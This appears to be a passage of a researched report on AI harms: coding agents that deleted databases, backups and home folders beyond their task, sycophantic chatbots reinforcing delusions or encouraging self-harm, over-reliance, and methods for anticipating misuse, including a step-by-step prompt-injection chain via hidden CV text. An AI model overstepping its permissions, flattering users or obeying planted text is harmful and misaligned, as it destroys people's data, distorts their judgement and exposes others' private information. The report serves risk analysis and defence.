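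Agents overwrote or altered files in 44% of the 207 cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets such as passwords in 17%. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved permanent loss. One user asked an agent to delete only the files the agent had created, and it deleted all the project's code. Another agent tried to delete a file named "~" and erased the user's home folder, because the computer treats that character as shorthand for the folder.

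Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the 290 reports, and approval requests that gave the user too little information were a factor in 31. A request typically shows the command rather than its effects. For example, even a user who reads every request carefully might approve an ordinary-looking command to build a program without knowing that a malicious component will read their access keys.

Permissions can also reach further than the person who grants them realises. In April 2026 a Cursor agent deleted the database of a startup called PocketOS. It took nine seconds, according to Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*. According to Tom Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, the agent was running on Anthropic's Claude Opus and had found an access key in code it was working on. It used the key to reach the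 live database and then deleted the backups too. By letting the agent read the code, the company had also given it access to everything the key could open.

Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live system for a test system and destroyed another developer's database. Backups restored only part of the data. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker. Published cases like these are good evidence of how agents fail but not of how often, since people rarely publish accounts of agents working correctly.

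The ranking tool's email feature poses the same risk. A recruiter might enable it to send one interview invitation, but the same permission would let the tool send four hundred rejections, which the recruiter could not undo the way they could restore a deleted file from a backup.

### Confidential material in prompts

Users can also cause harm by giving a tool information it should not have. Suppose a recruiter at a supermarket chain pastes an applicant's medical letter into a public chatbot and asks for a summary. Even if the summary is accurate, another company now holds a copy of the letter, and the chain may not know how long that company will keep it or who can read it.

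Lawsuits create a further risk because a federal court in New York has ruled that conversations with chatbots are not privileged, according to i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026). Privilege lets clients keep discussions with their lawyers secret from the other side. A manager who asks a chatbot how strong a dismissed worker's complaint is may therefore have to show the answer to that worker's lawyer. Court rulings give little idea of how often employees share confidential material, because most such prompts never become public.

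### Skills that decline

Checking an output requires the skill to recognise a mistake, and people may lose that skill if they use it less. Evidence comes from four Polish colonoscopy centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The AI is not a language model.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after its introduction. The ASCO Post reports that the 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures beforehand and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5, according to HMP Global Learning Network).

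The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the study was observational, so other changes at the centres could explain part of the result. The period with AI also lasted only about three months, which seems short for losing a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off. A missed growth would harm patients either way, but attention might be easier to restore than skill.

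### Why fewer errors may not mean less harm

The harm that reaches people depends on the errors users fail to catch. The number of uncaught errors is the number of outputs multiplied by the error rate and by the share of errors users miss. The following figures are invented.

| Case | Outputs | Error rate | Errors | Share caught | Errors left uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 80% | 10 |
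| Better model, less careful users | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 40% | 12 |
| Better model, same care, more use | 3,000 | 2% | 60 | 80% | 12 |

In the second row, the model makes fewer than half as many errors as the older one, but the number that users miss is slightly higher. Users would have to catch at least half of the newer model's errors to match the older model's result. In the third row, users are as careful as before, but they use the tool three times as much because it has improved.

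*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on supervising AI in fields where mistakes are costly, gives several reasons to expect these effects. Human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare errors, so better accuracy can make checking harder. The paper also cites Bastani and Cachon, who show that employers must pay supervisors more to stay vigilant as AI becomes more accurate. In the paper's own example of growing volume, AI triples the number of applications a public agency receives while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

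*Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an AI reviewer. The model claude-sonnet-5-5 checked financial summaries drafted by another AI and could look up each figure in the original accounts. When it had the true error rate, the lower that rate was, the fewer figures it looked up. The experiment did not test people, whose attention may fall by more or less.

The argument depends on how far catch rates fall, and this is its weak point. If users of the better model in the table caught 70% of errors, only 6 would get through and the improvement would be worthwhile. Anthropic's test showed a steep decline as requests accumulated, but not that attention falls when the danger becomes rarer. The type of error matters as well as the number. A better model might leave mainly small errors, which do less damage, or plausible ones, which users are less likely to notice. Providers therefore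 need to measure which errors users miss as well as which errors the model makes.

### Comparison with unassisted work

People can still do better with AI than without it. The doctors in the study by Chanda and colleagues raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with the assistant. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, and only one of the 46 doctors did worse overall. Shaw and Nave's results also favour using AI when it is reasonably accurate. If a right answer always added 25 points and a wrong one always took away 15, their chatbot would help on average as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time.

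People can also lose by trusting AI too little. In a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had access missed much of the benefit it could have given them.

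Over-reliance may also be weaker in ordinary practice than in experiments with planted errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial with real patients. The researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes whether the doctors had received the chatbot's assessment, and did little better than chance. This is evidence against wholesale copying, although such a comparison could miss a few bad decisions.

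These results support the argument that AI should be compared with unassisted human work, since perfection is not available. Human work can be poor. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable more than half a million people a year in the United States. In Anthropic's test, people let through 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and the automatic checker let through 116, so requiring human approval there would have made the agent more dangerous.

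Counting mistakes with and without the ranking tool is not enough to compare the two. Recruiters working alone make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one recruiter underrates may do well with another. A tool that misreads parental leave would disadvantage the same people at every supermarket that uses it, even if it made fewer mistakes in total. Recruiters may also become worse at reading applications after the company introduces the tool, so a test of their unaided work from two years ago may no longer show how they would perform without it.

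## How conversation with a chatbot can harm its user

In a private conversation with a chatbot, the person at risk is often the user, whereas a recruiter who trusts a wrong ranking usually harms somebody else. Someone who talks to a chatbot about a quarrel or a low mood is using it as its provider intends.

Suppose a man falls out with his sister over money and asks a chatbot whether he was right. It agrees with him. He returns every evening, the conversation grows to hundreds of messages, and he starts to suspect that his sister is turning the family against him. He stops talking to his friends about it. Eventually he sends her a message that the chatbot wrote, and she breaks off contact. He has broken no rules. Researchers have studied each of these steps, but the quality of their evidence varies widely.

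### How many users are in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was roughly 1.2 million of ChatGPT's approximately 800 million weekly users at the time. It also estimated that about 0.07%, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so the figures cannot be added together.

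The estimates do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. People who are already suicidal may turn to a chatbot because it is free and available at any hour. To find out whether it made them worse, researchers would have to compare them with similar people who did not use it, which the estimates do not do.

These estimates are also imprecise, because a system that looks for something rare will flag many people by mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of every 10,000 users are really planning suicide, and that a detector finds 9 of them. If it also wrongly flags 6 of the other 9,990, it flags 15 users in total, or 0.15%, and two in five of them are flagged by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says it has to tolerate some false positives. The detector also misses people who never mention their plans.

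The same share of a billion weekly users would be 1.5 million people. The share may well have changed, since both the models and their users have. In *Who's in Charge?*, a slightly newer study led by Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis. This figure is not comparable with OpenAI's estimate, because it counts conversations instead of people and covers many kinds of crisis.

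### Why chatbots flatter their users

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It comes partly from how developers train chatbots. They first train a model to predict text, then ask people which of several answers they prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and the developers train the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, this training rewards agreement. Developers now use other methods too, but human feedback is still important. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering.

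Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured sycophancy in 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

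The same researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to see what such answers do. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot, randomly assigned to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. After eight rounds of conversation, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the others did and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants only imagined being in a dispute.

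Making the chatbot sound less human did not protect people, and neither did telling them the advice came from an AI. So a label reminding the man in the example that he is talking to a machine would probably not help much. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view. This could explain why people became less willing to make peace, though the analysis was exploratory.

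Because participants were randomly assigned to chatbots, these experiments are good evidence that sycophantic advice changes what people think, but weaker evidence that it causes lasting harm. Participants reported their intentions straight after a single conversation, and the researchers did not check who later apologised. The experiments also tested models such as GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced.

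Participants rated the sycophantic answers as better and were keener to use that chatbot again. Sharma and colleagues found a similar preference among real users of Claude, who gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. A company that trained its model on such ratings, or judged its product by how often people return, could make the product more harmful while those measures improved.

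### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far. After hundreds of messages, that conversation consists mostly of the user's account of events and the chatbot's earlier agreement with it.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its safety rules. Two months afterwards, OpenAI reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a new set of long, difficult conversations. It chose conversations that were likely to cause failures, so ordinary performance may be better, but it also set the criteria for success.

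This weakness matters because the users most at risk may also have the longest conversations. A test of one alarming message and one reply would miss it.

### Reinforcing delusions

In psychiatry, a delusion is a belief that a person holds firmly whatever the evidence against it. A chatbot can reinforce a delusion without making anything up. The user voices a suspicion, the chatbot confirms it, and the user treats the confirmation as evidence and adds another suspicion. Friends might object or get tired of the subject, but a sycophantic chatbot keeps agreeing for as long as the user continues.

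Sharma and colleagues grouped and summarised about 7,200 Claude conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. The most common cause was flattering agreement with what the user already believed, and Claude rarely invented claims outright. Most of the conversations escalated, and users seldom tested their beliefs against reality. In some, Claude treated coincidences and technical faults as proof that relatives or government agencies were persecuting the user.

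*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of severe cases. The researchers obtained the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots and used an AI model to label the 391,562 messages. They found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. It usually responded to suicidal thoughts by acknowledging the person's feelings, but in a small number of cases it encouraged self-harm.

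Conversations tended to go on much longer after a message that expressed romantic interest or claimed that the chatbot was sentient. The logs cannot show whether such messages keep people talking or whether people who are already deeply involved are more likely to write and receive them.

The study also can't be used to estimate how common delusional conversations are, because many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and the researchers left out logs that showed no delusions. They also didn't compare these participants with users who stayed well, so chatbots may flatter those users just as much. The study is still a valuable record of serious cases, and journalists independently confirmed some of the events. Moore and colleagues also cite a review of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role.

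An outside test would need to reproduce the length and subject matter of these conversations. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test for chatbot behaviour linked to delusions, argues for this on the grounds that existing general chat logs do not capture what vulnerable people talk about over long periods.

### Emotional dependence

Some people become attached to a chatbot, miss it when they cannot use it, or come to prefer it to human company. Because of its design, a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab cannot show that chatbots make people lonely, though it is often cited as proof.

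*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' initial scores.

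But the participants decided how long to talk. Someone having a bad month might become lonelier and spend more time with ChatGPT, without either causing the other. On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the trial than at the beginning, but this is weak evidence that using ChatGPT helped, because the trial had no group that went without a chatbot. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the research questions the team registered in advance, which concerned voice and topic.

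The results for voice and topic are more reliable. Among people who spent the same time with ChatGPT, both voices were associated with less loneliness and dependence than text, so a more human-sounding product was not simply more harmful. This advantage faded with heavy use. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than conversations on freely chosen topics.

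Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on dependence in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, because they randomised how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship. They adjusted the internal workings of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

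At first, people found the warmer versions more engaging, by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. People with the warmer versions were also more attached to them. They felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points over the month, and this difference grew. They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional and social health was neither better nor worse than that of people with the colder versions.

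About 23% of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern, or one in every 11 if the conversations were also about emotional topics. The pattern was measured by questionnaire and is not a medical diagnosis. Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm model, and the typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to that level of warmth.

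Other results are mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion every day or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and a month later the word games proved more habit-forming than the companion. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites some studies that found more loneliness, some that found less and some that found no measurable effect. It concludes that the outcome appears to depend on the user, the chatbot and the pattern of use.

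### Advice that replaces the user's judgement

A chatbot can also harm people by deciding things that they would rather have decided themselves. Sharma and colleagues call this disempowerment and divide it into three kinds. A user may come to believe something false, adopt a moral judgement that does not fit their values, or act in a way that does not fit those values. For example, a man who sends his sister a message in the chatbot's words may be acting in a way that does not fit his values.

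The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because taking advice is not harmful in itself and people sensibly defer to doctors and lawyers. The most common severe risk was of false beliefs, and this risk was present in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The risk depended heavily on the subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

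In some conversations the harm seemed to have already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users had adopted a false belief and often acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In another 0.018%, they had done something that did not reflect their values. Many of these users had sent a partner or relative a message the chatbot had drafted and regretted it at once, because it did not sound like them.

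The true rates are probably higher, since the researchers could only count people who came back to the same conversation and described what had happened. But the estimates could also be too high, because an AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, classified the conversations and the researchers could not check users' accounts of their lives. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but a one-level difference matters on a four-level scale. Risky conversations also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people who leave feedback had changed.

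### The lawsuits

Families and state governments are now asking courts to hold companies responsible. In February 2026 a court in San Francisco coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about harming themselves (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The judge did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

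*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes thirteen more suits, filed on 13 and 14 October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not. They also allege that the company used sycophancy and imitated emotion to make users dependent. Claims about misleading the public may be easier to prove than claims about a death, because they depend largely on what the company said and knew. One of the private suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs.

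Some of the cases don't involve mental illness. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that she died after ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive. If that is true, she had asked an ordinary question and trusted the answer.

OpenAI says it does not aim to hold people's attention and trains ChatGPT to direct suicidal users to professional help. It has also added break reminders and expanded access to crisis lines. In October 2025 it reported that clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from its updated model than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time across the mental-health topics, and they did not assess what happened to users after receiving the answers. Character.AI, which offers chatbots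 that play characters, responded to similar concerns by announcing that it would end open-ended roleplay for under-18s.

### Whether companies owe users a duty of care

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm someone. American law has not settled whether chatbot companies owe their users this duty, or what it would require.

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) outlines the two established legal theories that plaintiffs mostly rely on. One is negligence, where they argue that the company was careless. The other is strict product liability, where they need to prove only that the product was defective and caused the harm. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died after using ChatGPT, argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

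The companies reply that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. American courts have dismissed suits that blamed songs, films and video games for deaths. Character.AI has also argued that product liability law does not cover a service or the ideas it conveys. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case against the company go ahead. She was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and she allowed product-liability claims about the app's design but not about the ideas it expressed.

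The companies also argue that they could not have foreseen the harm. A woman has sued OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI says that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Much of the dispute depends on whether OpenAI must be able to foresee which users will be harmed, or only that some will be. Product safety law usually requires only the second. A ladder maker, for example, is expected to know that people fall off ladders, even though it does not know who will. OpenAI cannot reliably predict which of its users will die by suicide, but it can predict from its own estimates that very many suicidal people will use ChatGPT in any given week. It has also known since at least August 2025 that its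 safeguards can fail in long conversations.

A duty to identify individuals at risk would be harder to justify. Companies would have to watch private conversations closely, and fear of lawsuits might lead them to end conversations with anyone who sounded distressed, including people with nobody else to talk to. OpenAI said in 2025 that, to respect users' privacy, it did not report those at risk of self-harm to the police, though it might report people who threatened others. A duty to design the product with reasonable care avoids most of these problems, but courts would still have to decide whether a better design would have prevented a particular death.

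### Rare harms among a billion users

The lawsuits and chat logs record cases that went badly, because people helped by a chatbot rarely sue or join a support group. But Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a therapy chatbot than on a waiting list. That chatbot was offered as treatment, so the result may not apply to general-purpose products.

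Even a harmless chatbot would be connected with many tragedies if it had a billion users. Suppose one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year. Then 100,000 of those users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some would have talked to it on their last day. A troubling final conversation shows how the chatbot behaved, which may be reason enough to fix it, but does not by itself show that the person would otherwise have lived.

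The same arithmetic also works against the companies, because if chatbots raised suicide risk by 1%, 1,000 more people would die each year. A 1% reduction would mean 1,000 fewer deaths. No existing trial could detect either effect, since the expected number of suicides among 2,000 people followed for a month is about 0.02.

Harm to a minority can also be lost in an average. If a chatbot slightly cheered up 990 people in a thousand and left the other ten much worse off, a trial might report a small benefit. Those ten might have been identifiable in advance, for example because they were already isolated or prone to delusions. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider vulnerable groups, but a general chatbot may not count as high-risk.

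Researchers cannot ethically assign suicidal people to a flattering chatbot to measure its effect. They will have to compare similar users whose chatbots behaved differently, for example before and after a company changed its safeguards. The companies hold most of the records researchers would need.

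## Finding foreseeable misuse before release

Before release, a developer has no record of how people use the product, so somebody has to predict what might go wrong. They should write a list of scenarios, each stating who does what with the product, what goes wrong and who suffers. Engineers in fields such as aviation, chemicals and medical devices have long made lists like this, and AI developers borrow most of their methods.

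### Describing the use and the people it affects

Finding foreseeable misuse starts with describing how people will use the product. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) argue in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* that the use determines which risks matter. For example, a model that sometimes invents details in its summaries is a small problem for someone reading film reviews but a large one for someone about to sign a contract. The description should cover the specific problem the AI is meant to solve, who works with it, who sees its output and where that output goes next.

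For the ranking tool, the software company might write that recruiters use it to fill shop-floor jobs, that they may have one afternoon to review 400 applications, and that the scores often reach store managers who have never seen the manual. Probably nobody at the company knows all of this. Piorkowski and colleagues note that knowledge about an AI system is spread across many roles, and recommend asking the people who know each part best. For example, sales staff may be the only ones who have heard what customers plan to do with the scores.

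The team then lists everyone the product could affect. For a hiring system, *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) lists the applicant, rival and future applicants, the hiring manager, the employer and its HR team, the system's developers, the applicant's family and particular demographic groups. Most of these people never use the system, so a list of users would leave them out.

Many companies use a form to organise this work. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes many such forms, including Microsoft's template for reviewing a product before deployment. In a classroom study, *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), teams filled in one of three prominent forms for an imaginary video chatbot, which in one version held first interviews with job candidates. Some governments already require such forms, but the study concluded only that they have the potential to help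 people imagine harms.

The most detailed questions for a product like the ranking tool come from Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. Working with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, they turned the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. Some suggest specific scenarios, such as a customer using a tool designed for screening engineers to screen executives, white text hidden in CVs, or recruiters relying too heavily on scores. But the question about foreseeable misuse is only a request for a list of the scenarios the provider has identified, with their likelihood and harms, so the provider still needs a way to find them.

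### Threat profiles

For deliberate misuse, NIST recommends writing threat profiles. Each profile identifies who might misuse the model, what chain of tasks they would have to complete, how the model would help with each task, and what harm would result. Developers should draft the profiles before training, using evidence about what similar models can do and how people have misused them, and add to them as new evidence appears.

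NIST wrote this advice for large general-purpose models, but it also works for the ranking tool. Suppose a thief wants the personal data of other applicants. The chain might look like this:

1. Hide an instruction in white text in a CV and apply for a job.
2. Wait for a recruiter to upload the CV.
3. Get the tool to treat the hidden text as an instruction.
4. Make the tool open the other applications in the folder.
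5. Make the tool email them to the thief.
6. Use the data for fraud.

The thief needs the tool only for steps 3 to 5. Writing out the chain also helps the company judge possible defences. Limiting the tool to emailing applicants would not help, because the thief is an applicant. Preventing the tool from opening other people's files while it reads a CV would break the chain at step 4.

The same weakness can require more than one threat profile. An applicant who only wants to come first in the ranking would also use hidden text, but would stop at step 3. Neither profile would lead the company to consider the hurried recruiter, because a threat profile starts with someone who intends to do wrong.

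### Walking through the user's task

Use-error analysis is better at finding mistakes by well-meaning people. It comes from human factors, the study of how people's abilities and working conditions affect the way they use equipment. The analyst breaks the user's task into steps, considers what the user might miss, misunderstand or do wrong at each one, and records the likely consequence.

A recruiter uploads the job description and the applications, looks at the ranking, reads the applications, and then invites or rejects people. The recruiter might think a score of 61 is meaningfully better than a score of 58. They might also reject people without reading their applications, because the screen lets them do so without opening an application. The evidence on over-reliance suggests the company should expect both errors.

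The method depends on describing the task as people actually do it. An analyst who copies the steps from the manual and assumes a quiet office will overlook the recruiter who has one afternoon to review 400 applications.

### Guidewords and STPA

A guideword is a short prompt, such as "no", "more", "late" or "other than", that a team applies to each function of a product in turn. The chemical industry developed this approach for its plants, where "more" might mean too much pressure in a pipe. For the ranking tool's email function, "more" could mean four hundred rejections instead of one invitation, and "late" could mean an invitation that arrives after the interview. "Other than", applied to the purpose of the ranking, could mean that a customer ranks its current staff and dismisses those at the bottom. Because the procedure is mechanical, it can reveal misuses that a team missed when it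 believed it had thought of everything.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for failures of control across a whole organisation. *E-LENS* (2025) sets out its steps, which for the ranking tool might go as follows:

1. Define the losses that nobody would accept. A qualified applicant loses a job for a reason unrelated to the work.
2. Define the hazardous states that could lead to a loss. Recruiters are relying on scores that no longer reflect the applications.
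3. Draw the control structure. One company supplies the language model, the software company builds and tests the tool, the supermarket's head of recruitment sets the rules, and recruiters act on the scores.
4. Find unsafe control actions. The software company keeps the tool running after the supplier has updated the model, without testing it again.
5. Work out what could cause them. The supplier might give no notice of updates, or the software company might test only its own code.

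Walking through the recruiter's task would not reveal this problem, because the recruiter does everything correctly. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA to AI because the safety of an AI product also depends on decisions by data teams, managers, executives and regulators.

There is some evidence that STPA finds more than older methods. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to its causes, and with failure mode and effects analysis, which considers how each part could fail. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements, but inexperienced analysts took longer to use it.

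*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This judgement was made in hindsight, and the pilot concerned a service's reliability rather than misuse.

### Learning from past incidents

A team can also start with harm that has already happened elsewhere. Buçinca and colleagues recall the algorithm that the British government used to predict exam grades in 2020, after the pandemic cancelled the exams. About 40% of students received lower grades than expected, and poorer students suffered disproportionately. The ranking tool also uses incomplete information to predict how well people will do, so its developers could check whether it marks people down for the school they attended or a gap in their career.

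Software can help find relevant cases. *RiskLens* (2026) describes earlier tools that collect reports of harm from online articles, or search an incident database for cases similar in meaning to a developer's own instructions to a model. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' disclosures, labelling both by who is harmed, the type of harm and the type of risk. A developer could label its own scenarios in the same way and look for kinds of incident they don't cover.

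Incident reports include only harm that somebody noticed and published. Rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected, so hiring tools may look safer in an incident database than they are.

### Red-teaming and trials with ordinary users

In red-teaming, a developer asks people to attack the product. NIST recommends giving the team a specific goal and at least as much information as a real attacker would have. The team should be independent of the developer and have an incentive to succeed. If the team has less time or money than an attacker would, the developer can compensate by making the team's task easier. For the ranking tool, the goal might be to get an unqualified applicant ranked first using only the text of a CV.

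Red teams are supposed to cause trouble, so they reveal little about how people behave when they are trying to do their job. To learn that, the company needs trials with ordinary recruiters, a realistic workload and some planted errors. It should watch what the recruiters do instead of asking whether they understood the manual, since people can understand a warning and still ignore it.

Small trials can miss fairly common misuse. If 20 recruiters take part and none rejects an application unread, about 14% of recruiters could still do so, because at that rate a trial of 20 has a 5% chance of showing no cases. A one-afternoon trial also can't show how recruiters will behave after six months of mostly good rankings.

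Some harm does not depend on the recruiter's behaviour. The company can test for it by submitting the same CV twice, once with a year of parental leave and once without, and comparing the scores. Punzi and colleagues suggest similar tests with varied applicant profiles as evidence for the company's files.

### Eight scenarios for the ranking tool

Together, these methods could give the software company the following list. It is a starting point and does not yet rank the scenarios by seriousness.

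| Case | Scenario | Who is harmed | How the company could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use that still causes harm | Recruiters follow the manual, but the tool gives lower scores to people who took parental leave. | Mostly women | Comparing scores for paired CVs |
| Intended use that still causes harm | The supplier updates the language model and the scores become less accurate. | People who apply after the update | STPA |
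| Straying without ill intent | A hurried recruiter rejects everyone below 60 unread. | Qualified applicants with low scores | Use-error analysis, user trials |
| Straying without ill intent | A customer ranks its own staff to decide whom to dismiss. | Employees | Guidewords, talking to sales staff |
| Deliberate misuse by an authorised user | A recruiter tells the tool to mark down long careers. | Older applicants | Threat profile |
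| Deliberate misuse by an authorised user | A recruiter uses the tool to find the address of a former partner who has applied for a job. | The former partner | Threat profile, list of affected people |
| Attack by an outsider | An applicant hides text that puts their own CV first. | Other applicants | Questions by Punzi and colleagues, red-teaming |
| Attack by an outsider | A thief hides text that makes the tool email out other applications. | Everyone in the folder | Threat profile, red-teaming |

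Some scenarios could belong in two rows. The customer that uses the tool to rank its staff may think this is its intended use, or may know that the manual forbids it. The company should record both possibilities, because a clearer manual would help only in the first case.

### Asking a language model to suggest harms

Language models can produce scenarios quickly. AHA!, a system built by Buçinca and colleagues, makes a grid with the people an AI product affects in the rows and the AI's possible errors in the columns. For each cell, it writes the beginning of a short story. In one, for example, the reader is an applicant the AI has wrongly judged unqualified. Online workers and a language model describe what happens next.

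The researchers collected 4,113 harms for five imaginary systems, using 98 workers and GPT-3, which is now several generations old. The workers and the model found similar numbers of distinct harms but different types, so their combined list was more varied than either alone. Nine professionals who reviewed the results found harms they believed they would have missed. They also warned that people using the system would have too many ideas instead of too few, and that reviewing them all would be demanding. Newer models can write even longer lists, so the reviewing work has probably grown.

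In early tests, the researchers noticed that when a story did not explain what the AI's output was for, people and the model tended to describe problematic uses instead of consequences. They reworded the stories to prevent this, but a team looking for misuse might prefer the original wording.

*Farsight* (2024) tested a tool that works inside the software where developers write instructions for a model. The tool shows related incidents and suggests possible uses, affected people and harms, which the developer can edit. Forty-two employees of a large technology company each used either the full tool, a simpler version or a written guide. Before and after this, they listed, without help, possible harms of a text summariser.

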